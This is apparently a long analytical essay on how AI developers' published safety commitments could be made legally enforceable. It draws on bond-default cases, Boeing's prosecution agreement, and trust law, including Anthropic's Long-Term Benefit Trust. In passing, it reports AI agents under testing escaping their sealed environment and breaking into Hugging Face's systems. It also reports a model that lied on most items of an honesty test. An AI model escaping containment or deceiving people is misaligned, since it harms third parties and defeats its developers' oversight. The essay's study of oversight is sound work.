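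A promise never to do something doesn't need a deadline. In its policy of May 2025, Anthropic promised not to impose "contractual non-disparagement obligations on employees, candidates, or former employees" that could discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. One contract with such a clause would nearly prove a breach, and the employee who signed it would have a copy. Compliance is much harder to prove. If no such contract ever comes to light, Anthropic may have kept its promise, or the clause may have deterred the people who signed it from speaking up.

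Most of the important commitments in safety frameworks are if-then rules. OpenAI's framework, for example, commits the company to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold if it lacks the necessary safeguards. To prove a breach, an outsider must show that the model has the capability and that the safeguards fall short.

Even the first half may be impossible to prove. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky describes the ideal test of whether a model could coach a novice through making a biological weapon. Testers would give some novices the model and others only textbooks and search engines, then see who succeeds. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes, which range from laboratory work with a harmless pathogen to written questions about biology. The simpler tests are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails them probably lacks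 the ability, provided that the testers tried hard enough to draw it out, but a model that passes may or may not have it. A developer can therefore report honest scores that don't settle whether the model has reached the threshold.

A numerical threshold leaves less room for dispute over whether a developer has breached a commitment. xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later, and it lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI didn't dispute the measurement but argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 percent of the time. That may be a coincidence, but a company that knows the exact limit can aim just below it.

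Some commitments concern a standard of care. xAI writes that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", without describing them. Courts often decide what counts as appropriate or reasonable, as when a patient sues a surgeon, but they hear experts from both sides and can order the defendant to hand over records, which someone reading a framework on a website cannot do.

Aspirations are weaker still. Google DeepMind writes that it is "actively researching approaches to addressing models" at its highest level of misalignment risk. It would break this promise only if it stopped the research altogether.

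| Kind of promise | Date | Amount | Visible from outside | Free of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dated act | Yes | Rarely | If the company publishes the result | Mostly |
| Prohibited act | Applies at all times | One instance is enough | If someone comes forward | Mostly |
| If-then threshold | Starts when the condition is met | Only if the threshold is a number | If the company discloses its test results | Seldom |
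| Standard of care | No | No | Seldom | No |
| Aspiration | No | No | Seldom | No |

Wexcombe's commitment combines four of these kinds in one sentence. If the model has reached a threshold, the commitment prohibits its release until the safeguards are "adequate", and it sets a date for the report. The date is the clearest part, but proving that the report is late also requires proving that the model reached the threshold.

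### How much the twelve frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues did their study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18.

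These figures do not show what share of the promises a court could enforce. Many of the criteria ask whether a framework covers a subject at all, such as the search for unknown risks, and the researchers call their standard aspirational. They also scored only the published text, so a careful company with a terse framework does badly. (SaferAI helped G42 to write its framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.)

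The detailed findings are more useful for judging whether anyone could prove a breach. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, so Wexcombe's promise to publish its testers' report is unusual. The four companies with the best commitments to halt development earned only half marks for them. xAI was one of the four, although it writes only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

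Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both loosened their wording. In February 2025, xAI's draft committed it to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it wrote only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind used to write that it would update its safety cases (its written arguments that a model is safe enough) through further attacks on the model and revised ideas about the threat. It now writes that it may update them if it considers this necessary. Changing "will" to "may" makes a breach practically impossible, because it leaves the company free not to act.

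Stelling and colleagues also calculated how a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had on each criterion. It would get 51 percent overall, 75 percent on governance (who decides, who audits and what the company reports) and only 28 percent on analysing risk, which includes setting thresholds. Companies could therefore copy fairly good promises about audits and reports from one another today, but none has yet written a good one about how dangerous a model may become.

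### Late reports and bond defaults

Bondholders have also tried to prove defaults without a missed payment. In 2006, some American companies failed to file their quarterly or annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on time, often because they were investigating whether they had backdated share options for their staff. They kept paying interest, but hedge funds that held their bonds declared defaults, hoping for early repayment or a fee for granting a waiver. The funds relied on a common covenant that required a company to send the trustee copies of its SEC reports within 15 days of filing them. The companies answered that they had not filed the reports, so the 15 days had not started.

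The bondholders won the first case, *Bank of N.Y. v BearingPoint, Inc* (2006). Justice Fried of New York's trial court held that the covenant obliged BearingPoint, a consulting company, to file its reports on time. He reasoned that the indenture would otherwise fail in its purpose of giving investors the information they needed to protect themselves. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's client memo *Lawsuits Bring Indenture Reporting Requirements into the Spotlight* (2006) lists the arguments he rejected, including that BearingPoint had warned buyers it might file late and that many other indentures required timely filing in much plainer words. CFO reported that the ruling also allowed holders of BearingPoint's other bonds to seek to declare defaults. BearingPoint eventually settled by agreeing to pay a higher interest rate.

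Federal judges then reached the opposite conclusion. In 2007, a court in Texas found that Cyberonics, a maker of medical devices, had not defaulted under a very similar covenant. An appeals court gave fuller reasons in *UnitedHealth Group Inc. v. Wilmington Trust Co* (2008). UnitedHealth, a health insurer, missed a deadline of 9 August 2006 for a quarterly report. The next day, it explained the delay to the SEC and attached 44 pages containing substantially the same information as the report would. Funds holding more than a quarter of an $850 million bond issue gave notice of default, waited 60 days, and demanded immediate repayment of the whole principal. UnitedHealth never missed a payment, and when it filed the report almost seven months late, the figures differed by less than 1 percent from those it had already supplied.

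Judge Murphy's opinion decided the case on the covenant's wording. The covenant gave UnitedHealth 15 days from filing, so the period began only when it actually filed. She compared this with a model indenture from 1967, which counted the 15 days from the date the company "is required to file". UnitedHealth would probably have been in default under the older wording. She also noted that the BearingPoint opinion had quoted the covenant with an ellipsis in place of the crucial words about timing.

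The trustee objected that a duty to forward public documents is worthless when anyone can download them. Murphy accepted that the clause might have little value in the internet age, but she refused to add a duty the parties had not agreed to. In 2009, another appeals court ruled for Affiliated Computer Services, which had filed its annual report four months late and sent the trustee a copy two days after that, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. The court also held that the Trust Indenture Act requires companies to pass on their SEC reports but does not separately require them to file on time, Courthouse News reported.

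Courts would probably read an enforceable safety commitment just as literally. If so, a developer's deadlines should run from calendar dates, as in the 1967 model, not from events the developer controls. Wexcombe's promise is weaker because its 30 days start when Wexcombe releases a model.

The size of the demand may partly explain the judges' reluctance. The funds wanted $850 million back because of a late report, and they already had most of its contents. When Murphy rejected the separate claim that UnitedHealth had dealt unfairly with its bondholders, she gave weight to the company's continued payments to them. A developer has no payments to point to, but it could similarly argue that nobody had suffered from its lapse.

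### Boeing's compliance programme

A standard of care is easier to enforce if the contract names someone to decide whether the company has met it. Boeing promised to meet such a standard in January 2021, when it signed a deferred prosecution agreement that let the US Justice Department alone decide whether Boeing had broken the agreement. In such agreements, prosecutors file a criminal charge but drop it later if the company keeps its promises. The department charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive the aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, after two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and to run a compliance programme that would prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. It reported on the programme itself, without an independent monitor.

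In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. On 14 May, the department told the federal court in Texas that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce the anti-fraud programme it had promised. The finding did not concern the panel. Boeing had 30 days to respond and maintained that it had honoured the agreement.

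No court decided who was right. In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December, partly because of the terms for choosing the monitor. In May 2025, the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute in return for about $1.1 billion of payments and spending, with a compliance consultant instead of a monitor. O'Connor criticised this arrangement too, but dismissed the charge in November 2025.

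The department could therefore act on a vague promise without first proving the breach at a trial. A private trustee would struggle to get the same power, because few developers would willingly give a trustee sole discretion to declare a breach. Boeing had good reason to negotiate, since the department had already filed a charge and Boeing had admitted the facts behind it. Boeing's case also counts against letting a company report on itself, since the department announced the breach only after the three years were over.

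### Three disputed AI cases

No court appears to have ruled on an alleged breach of an AI safety framework, but three public disputes show how the different kinds of commitment work in practice.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cyber abilities. The Midas Project alleged that this classification required safeguards against misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend) and that OpenAI had released the model without adequate ones. By Gallagher's account, OpenAI announced at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI argued that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards to apply only if a model could also work autonomously for long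 periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Outsiders usually cannot establish whether a model meets such a condition, but OpenAI had announced that this one did. The parties disagreed about what the condition required. The UnitedHealth decision suggests a court would focus on the words and give little weight to OpenAI's private intent, which would help the Midas Project if the text is as clear as the group claims. On OpenAI's reading, the duty depends on an ability that nobody can measure well, so outsiders could hardly ever show a breach. In practice, OpenAI also decided the question itself, because no independent body could settle it before the release.

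The second dispute concerned timing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental. It published the model card, a document describing the model's abilities, limits and safety tests, on 16 April. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such information about significant new models. It took the view that a card was due when a model became generally available, and that an experimental version came before that. In August, sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Whether the three-week gap made the card late depended on the meaning of "release" and on a deadline that nobody had written down. Critics also complained that the first card contained little detail, but the promise had not specified how much was required.

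In the third case, there was clear harm but perhaps no broken promise. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, lists the intrusion among several containment failures that AI organisations disclosed within a few weeks.

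OpenAI's framework mostly required safeguards for deploying High models and developing Critical ones. The agents were part of a test, not a product, and OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical. Someone could still argue that the framework's more general language implied a duty to contain the agents, but that duty would be a standard of care, and nobody had been appointed to apply it. OpenAI started rewriting the framework the following month, which suggests that the old text had a gap. A trustee who could enforce only published commitments might have had no claim, although Hugging Face, as an identifiable victim, could have relied on ordinary law.

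The intrusion was also more visible than most AI safety failures because the victim noticed it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues for mandatory incident reporting, backed by powers to investigate serious incidents. A contract could apply the same idea on a smaller scale by requiring the developer to report any break-in by its own models. An event outside the company would trigger this duty, whatever the developer thought about its thresholds.

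### Materiality, notice and time to cure

If every lapse counted as a default, a developer would face enforcement over trivia. Contracts usually avoid this by requiring that a breach be material. American courts consider, among other things, how much of the expected benefit the other party has lost and how likely the party in breach is to put things right. For statements to investors, the Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) is whether a reasonable investor would probably have thought the information important. Neither test fits a safety commitment exactly, because the people the commitment protects are not buying anything. A sensible substitute might be to treat a breach as material if keeping the promise could have changed whether the developer released a model or what safeguards it released the model with. Skipping an evaluation would be material under this test,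 but mislabelling a chart in the report normally wouldn't be.

The word "material" is also open to dispute. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first replied that the existing ones applied and later that it had carried out additional ones. Some of the improvement may have come from running the model for longer on each problem, and perhaps Google did not consider that material. If the framework had specified a rise of, say, 10 points on a named test, Google could not have argued that the increase fell short.

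The BearingPoint and UnitedHealth indentures both gave the company 60 days after notice to cure a breach. This avoids lawsuits over honest mistakes. Anthropic's three-day delay with its evaluations in 2024, for example, would have ended before anyone could have sent notice.

Notice works badly for hidden breaches, because nobody can complain about a breach they do not know about, so the cure period never starts. A cure period also assumes that doing the thing late is nearly as good as doing it on time, which is reasonable for a report but not for the release of a dangerous model. An attacker can use the model on the day it is released, and if its weights are stolen or published, the developer cannot get them back. Indentures already vary the cure period by type of breach, and often allow none for failure to repay principal when it is due. A safety agreement could likewise allow a few days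 for a late report and none for a prohibited release. A developer that has released a model without a required test should have to suspend access while it carries out the test, because otherwise the cure period just gives it extra time on the market.

### Expert decisions and false alarms

Commercial contracts often send technical disputes to an expert instead of a court, a process called expert determination. When one company buys another, for instance, the two sides commonly let an independent accountant settle disagreements about the final price. Expert determination is usually much faster than a lawsuit, and the result is hard to challenge. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services* (1992), England's Court of Appeal held that the parties had agreed to accept their accountants' figure. A mistake in it would not have been enough to set it aside unless the accountants had departed from their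 instructions.

The parties therefore have to word the question for the expert carefully. An expert can say whether a model completed 60 percent of a list of tasks. If the question is whether the safeguards are "adequate", the parties will just have the same argument before the expert instead of a court. The developer would also want an expert who could keep secrets, and the trustee would want one who did not depend on the developer for work.

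Even a good expert reviewer will sometimes be wrong, and when breaches are rare, many of the reviewer's alarms will be false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer commits a breach in 5 percent of quarters, and that the reviewer is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not there has been a breach. In 1,000 quarters, the developer will commit a breach in 50, and the reviewer will catch 45 of them. But the reviewer will also raise a false alarm in 95 of the other 950 quarters, so only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32 percent, will be true.

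In general, if *p* is the chance of a breach and *a* is the reviewer's accuracy, the share of alarms that are true is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

Most of the alarms are false because quarters without a breach far outnumber quarters with one. A clean report is much more reliable. Of the 860 quarters without an alarm, only five contain a breach, so a clean report lowers the chance of a breach from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent.

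Having a second reviewer check every alarm makes the confirmed alarms much more reliable. If the second reviewer is equally accurate and works independently, about 81 percent of the alarms that both support will be true. However, together they catch only 81 percent of the breaches, compared with 90 percent for one reviewer. The improvement in reliability also depends on their independence, because two reviewers who read the same documents from the developer will tend to make the same mistakes.

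Greater accuracy has a similar effect. In a sample clause LawAI wrote for a hypothetical law, an automated tool would decide whether the law covered a particular AI model, and it could be wrong at most 1 percent of the time in each direction. If a reviewer of safety commitments met that standard, about 84 percent of the reviewer's alarms would be correct, given the same rate of breaches. But nobody has shown that a reviewer could judge something like the adequacy of safeguards that accurately.

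A single alarm should therefore lead to a closer look before any lawsuit or public accusation. It may still justify a short delay. Suppose delaying a release by two weeks costs the developer $10 million and prevents $100 million of harm if the alarm is true. If the chance of that is 32 percent, the delay prevents $32 million of harm on average, which is more than it costs, even though the alarm is probably false.

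### A promise whose breach someone could prove

Wexcombe and its trustee could replace the first two clauses of their agreement, which state the promise and define the threshold, with something like this. All the numbers are invented.

> 1. "Release" means giving anyone outside Wexcombe access to a model, under any label. It does not include access for the Testers named in the schedule.
> 2. Wexcombe will give the Testers every new model at least 45 days before release. It will do the same for any update that scores 5 points higher than the previous version on the short test in the schedule.
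> 3. A model reaches the Cyber Threshold if it completes at least 60 percent of the tasks in the schedule when the Testers run them.
> 4. Wexcombe will not release a model that reaches the Cyber Threshold unless the Testers find that fewer than 2 percent of the attacks in the schedule get past its safeguards.
> 5. Wexcombe will publish the Testers' report by the day of release. It may remove only details that the Testers agree would help an attacker.
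> 6. On the first working day of January, April, July and October, Wexcombe will publish a list of every model it has tested, released or used internally in the previous quarter, with the scores. If there are none, it will say so.
> 7. If a Wexcombe model enters another organisation's computers without permission, Wexcombe will tell the Trustee within 72 hours of finding out.
> 8. The expert named in the schedule will decide any dispute about the tests within 14 days. Until then, Wexcombe will not release the model or, if it is already released, will suspend access to it.
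> 9. Wexcombe has 10 days after notice to cure a breach of clause 5, 6 or 7. It cannot cure a breach of clause 2 or 4.

Clause 6 is the closest thing here to a payment stream. The list is due on fixed days whether or not Wexcombe has released anything, so anyone can see a breach if it doesn't appear. The original promise required a report only if a model had reached the threshold, so an outsider could not tell whether a missing report meant that Wexcombe had broken its promise or that the model was below the threshold. Clause 1 prevents Wexcombe from delaying its duties by calling a release experimental. Clause 5 removes the month in which attackers could use a model before the public saw the testers' findings.

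Clauses 2 and 3 move the first judgement about whether a model has reached the threshold from Wexcombe to the testers, who run the tasks and count the results. This makes the judgement more certain but less accurate, because the 60 percent line measures performance on a list of tasks, not danger itself. Wexcombe could train a model to score 59 percent, and the tasks will become outdated as models improve, so the trustee needs a regular chance to propose harder ones. Wexcombe could accept them at once, since the agreement lets it strengthen the promise at any time.

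The new wording does not stop Wexcombe from leaving a model off the list. If Wexcombe trained a powerful model, used it only inside the company and never sent it to the testers, the list would still appear on the first working day of the quarter and look complete. No document would be missing, so the trustee would depend on someone inside Wexcombe to reveal that the list was false.

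## Forms of trust and what each lets a trustee do

Only the Trustee can enforce Wexcombe's agreement, so the public depends on the Trustee to act. Suppose Wexcombe's quarterly list does not appear in January, and the Trustee does nothing because it doesn't want to upset the company that pays it. Whether anyone can take the Trustee to court depends on the kind of trust the parties created.

In any trust, a founder (the settlor) gives property to a trustee, who must use it for other people or for a purpose. The property can be the right to enforce a promise, because a person can own and transfer rights under a contract. It can also be a share in a company, which usually gives the trustee votes. Anthropic put a share into its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which limits what the trustees can do if the company breaks a promise.

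### Four forms of trust

In an indenture trust, the trustee holds the benefit of the company's promises, plus any assets the company has pledged as security. The bondholders can sue the trustee if it neglects its duties, and they have good reason to watch it because they lose money if it fails. A safety commitment has no bondholders, so if a developer copied an indenture without the bonds, nobody could sue the trustee or give it instructions.

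A private trust benefits particular people, such as the settlor's children, or a class whose members the trustee can identify, such as a company's pensioners. Any beneficiary can sue the trustee. The public is too large a class to be the beneficiary of a private trust. In *R v District Auditor, ex parte West Yorkshire* (1986), a county council facing abolition had tried to put £400,000 in trust for the county's inhabitants. An English court held the trust invalid because a class of about 2.5 million people was too large to be workable.

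Wexcombe could set up a private trust for a smaller group, such as the patients of the hospital group that buys its model. But the trustee would then have to put the patients' interests first, even if that meant not making Wexcombe keep its promise. If Wexcombe released a dangerous model and offered the patients $50 million to drop the matter, the trustee might be right to accept.

A charitable trust can serve the whole public because it has a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The purpose must be one the law accepts, such as relieving poverty, advancing education or health, or benefiting the community in some other way. Preventing AI-assisted attacks would probably qualify. The state attorney general is the main person who can sue the trustees, but a fellow trustee can too, as can the settlor in many states.

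Pennsylvania's attorney general used this power in 2002, when the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company. He obtained an injunction, and the trustees dropped the sale although they had a bid of about $12.5 billion. He was also running for governor, and many people in the town of Hershey opposed the sale. An attorney general has much less reason to sue a trustee that has quietly overlooked a late safety report. (AI companies can attract this kind of attention, however. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained undertakings from OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled.)

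Judges traditionally rejected trusts for non-charitable purposes because nobody could enforce them. In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), an English court struck down a trust that held nearly all the shares in the company behind the *Observer* newspaper. One of its purposes was to preserve the independence and integrity of newspapers. The judge found the purposes too vague, and the trust had no beneficiary who could go to court if the trustees ignored them.

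Delaware now allows non-charitable purpose trusts by statute. The trust agreement can name an enforcer, who has the right to make the trustees do their duty. Because the settlor writes the agreement, the settlor also picks the enforcer. A company could therefore create a valid purpose trust and give the right to enforce it only to people who would prefer the trust to do nothing.

| Form | What the trustee holds | Who or what it serves | Who can sue the trustee | Weak point for a safety commitment |
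|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indenture trust | The company's promises, and any security | Bondholders | Bondholders | There are no bondholders |
| Private trust | Any property, including promises | Named people or an identifiable class | Any beneficiary | The public is too large a class |
| Charitable trust | Any property, including promises | A charitable purpose | Mainly the attorney general | The attorney general may not be interested |
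| Purpose trust (Delaware) | Any property, including promises | A non-charitable purpose | The enforcer | The company may choose a friendly enforcer |

The first four columns describe existing law, and the last is a judgement about how each form would suit an AI developer.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its trust in 2023 as a purpose trust under Delaware law, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who all advised Anthropic on the trust's design. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company combines profit with its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit and with the interests of people affected by its conduct.

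The trustees hold a single share of a special class, Class T. It carries no right to profits and no vote on most matters, but it generally lets them elect and remove the "Class T directors", who form a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, sets out these terms. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News's *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the shares began trading on 19 November.

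The Trust chooses four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's seven co-founders effectively choose the other three, because their company, Founder LLC, holds a share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. That percentage stays the same however many shares Anthropic sells. According to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how Founder LLC votes, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't decide this alone.

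The Trust's four directors can outvote the other three only if all four seats are filled and the four agree. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, posted on 7 October 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out that one of the Trust's seats had been empty since May and that the chief executive could break a tie, so the Trust's three remaining directors could have lost to the other three. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the rules for one of the Trust's seats are "trickier" than for the rest, which matters because the Trust's majority is only one vote.

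The five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board picked the original five after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their successors to one-year terms, after consulting the directors and the chief executive. Only Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, remains from the original group. Two others left around January 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court. Anthropic has also announced that the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

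Morley and colleagues write that the trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also warn the Trust before taking certain major steps, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A warning gives the trustees time to act through the directors they chose, but it doesn't let them forbid the transfer.

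### Who can override the trustees or sue them

The 2023 design allowed three ways to change the Trust or its powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, until the trustees gained the power to choose a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders, which was to grow over time, could make a change without the trustees. Morley and colleagues call this third route a failsafe against the trustees' actions.

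Anthropic defended the failsafe by saying that the Trust was an experiment and that "it is also rare to get something like this right on the first try". That is a fair reason for allowing changes, but it doesn't explain why stockholders should be able to make them without the trustees. A trust meant to resist pressure for profit is most useful when stockholders dislike what it is doing, which is also when they would want to use the failsafe.

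The listing seems to have changed who could overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders to do so if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters. He describes these votes as almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an employee who joins a competitor loses these votes.

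Public investors can't outvote the founders, and Google and Amazon are receiving shares that normally carry no votes. The main threat to the Trust therefore comes from people inside Anthropic, whose decisions the Trust is supposed to check. These insiders may protect the mission better than outside investors would, especially if most of the employees' votes belong to people who are giving away their shares. But if the founders and staff agreed that a safety rule was holding the company back, the trustees might not be able to stop them from dropping it.

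This arrangement ends if fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days. After a 450-day transition, Anthropic cancels the founders' and employees' special shares without paying for them, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Trust would keep its right to choose directors if its own share was still in place, and public stockholders would elect the rest, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. This change would make the Trust much more powerful, but it might not happen for decades.

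Morley and colleagues write that the right to sue the trustees belongs to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. They don't say what percentage of shares is required. At the offer price, 1 percent of the company was worth about $11 billion, so even a low requirement would exclude almost everyone.

These enforcers are also more likely to complain about too much caution than too little. If the trustees replaced a director to stop a profitable release, Anthropic or its large investors might argue that the trustees had neglected the company's finances. If the trustees ignored a dangerous release, the people at risk couldn't sue, and Anthropic would have little reason to. A large stockholder who cared about safety could sue, but the design doesn't ensure that one exists.

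Outsiders couldn't check any of this until recently, because Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement. loops was still asking for it on 7 October. Rijo lists "the trust and founder agreements" as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to the S-1, so the agreement now appears to be public.

### Whether the Trust is weak

Anthropic justifies the Trust by pointing out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors can consider the public's interests, but the public can't hold them to account. Unlike customers and suppliers, who can bargain with the company, someone killed in an AI-assisted attack may never have dealt with it. Anthropic therefore created what it calls "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes but no financial interest.

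Anthropic didn't expect the Trust to interfere in everyday business. The Trust was meant for extreme events. For example, it was meant to ensure that Anthropic's leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks even if a rival might reach the market first. In 2023, Anthropic also wrote that it wasn't yet ready to recommend the structure to other companies.

In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic hadn't shown that the Trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Part of the complaint was about secrecy, since outsiders couldn't find out how large a supermajority the failsafe required. Publishing the agreement resolves that part. The concern that stockholders could block the Trust remains, but it now applies to founders and employees instead of investors.

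People also disagree about the Trust's members and the directors it has chosen. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the Trust for choosing at least one director with no visible focus on existential risk. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its original members included Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, but he left in 2024. The directors it has chosen include Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis.

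Experience running a large company may help if the trustees and directors ever have to confront a chief executive. Narasimhan also sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). loops infers that the Trust chose Liddell too, so the committee probably consists entirely of directors chosen by the Trust. But neither Narasimhan nor Liddell is a specialist in AI safety, so they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

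The Trust doesn't appear to have removed a director or publicly opposed the company. It may have had no reason to, or it may have settled disagreements in private, so this is weak evidence either way. OpenAI's experience suggests such powers are hard to use. Its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

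The critics are right that the Trust can't reliably overrule a united company, but it is more useful when the company is divided. If the founders disagreed about a release and the staff were split, nobody could easily assemble the votes to override the trustees, and four of the seven directors could decide the matter.

### Choosing directors and enforcing a promise

Even if nobody could override the Trust, it would be a poor tool for enforcing a published commitment. Anthropic's announcement, its lawyers' account and the S-1's summary of Class T stock do not mention a right to sue if Anthropic breaks its Responsible Scaling Policy. The trustees hold a share in the company, but nothing in these documents suggests that they also have a legal right to have its promises kept.

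Suppose Anthropic released a model without a test that its policy required. The trustees could ask for documents and raise the matter with the directors they had chosen. They couldn't give those directors orders, because Delaware directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole. If the directors did nothing, the trustees could replace them. The new directors might then order the test or dismiss the chief executive, which the Trust can't do itself (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). By then, people might have been using the model for months.

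A trustee who held the promise could sue without first having to persuade any directors or decide whether the missing test justified changing the leadership of a trillion-dollar company.

The Trust might not be able to sue over Anthropic's general duty to balance profit against the public benefit. Its one Class T share is a tiny fraction of the company's shares and has no market price, so it probably falls short of the stake that Delaware law requires. Public investors can meet the requirement more easily now that the $2 million threshold for listed companies applies. At the offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would have been enough.

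Such a lawsuit would still be hard to win. Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. The court would also decide whether the directors had balanced competing interests, not whether Anthropic had run a particular test on time.

The table compares the Trust with the trustee of an ordinary bond. The entries for Anthropic reflect the powers that its published descriptions mention.

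| Power | Anthropic's Trust | Bond trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and remove directors | Yes, four of seven | No |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Only through the directors | No |
| Get information | Can ask for it, with some exceptions | Receives regular certificates |
| Stop the company from weakening its promises | No, the company only has to consult it about its safety policy | Usually, unless enough bondholders agree |
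| Declare a breach | None mentioned | Yes |
| Sue to enforce the promises | None mentioned | Yes |

The Trust's role in outside reviews under the Responsible Scaling Policy might help it discover a breach, but Anthropic's board could remove that role by amending the policy.

The power to choose directors does have an advantage when a developer has broken no clear promise, as may have been true when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A trust that chose OpenAI's directors could have demanded an explanation and replaced the directors if the answer was bad enough. Directors can also respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when the developer wrote its policy.

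The two powers therefore suit different problems. When a report is late, someone needs the power to demand it. Threatening to replace the board over it has little force, because everyone knows that doing so would be absurd. If a company's leaders have become reckless, suing them for one document after another won't help much, so someone needs the power to replace them.

A trust could have both powers. For example, Anthropic could sign a contract promising the trustees that it would publish its Risk Reports on time, and the trustees would hold that promise alongside their share. To enforce the promise, they would need money for lawyers and would have to give evidence to a court, whereas they can act against a director simply because they have lost confidence in that director.

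### Money for Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has used a purpose trust to fund the Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram. In 2019, the company, then called Facebook, created a trust for the board and promised an initial $130 million. The current agreement, published by the Oversight Board (2026), establishes an irrevocable non-charitable trust under Delaware law.

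"Irrevocable" means that Meta can't simply cancel the trust and take back the money, but the terms can still change. The agreement lists three amendments in 2020 and another in 2023. It was completely restated in June 2025 and amended again that December. The Oversight Board (2023) amendment has a space for Meta to sign its consent as settlor, so Meta apparently kept a say in at least some of the changes.

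The trust protects the panel's budget, which makes it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome decision immediately. Meta has separately promised to follow the panel's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. If Meta stopped doing so, the panel would still have the money to criticise it, but that money wouldn't give it a right to sue. Meta can also decline to refill the trust when it runs low.

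A safety trustee needs the same protection for its budget, because a lawsuit to make Wexcombe publish a report wouldn't recover any money to cover the trustee's fees. If Wexcombe paid the Trustee's bills as they arrived, Wexcombe could stop paying when the Trustee sued.

### Promises to AI systems

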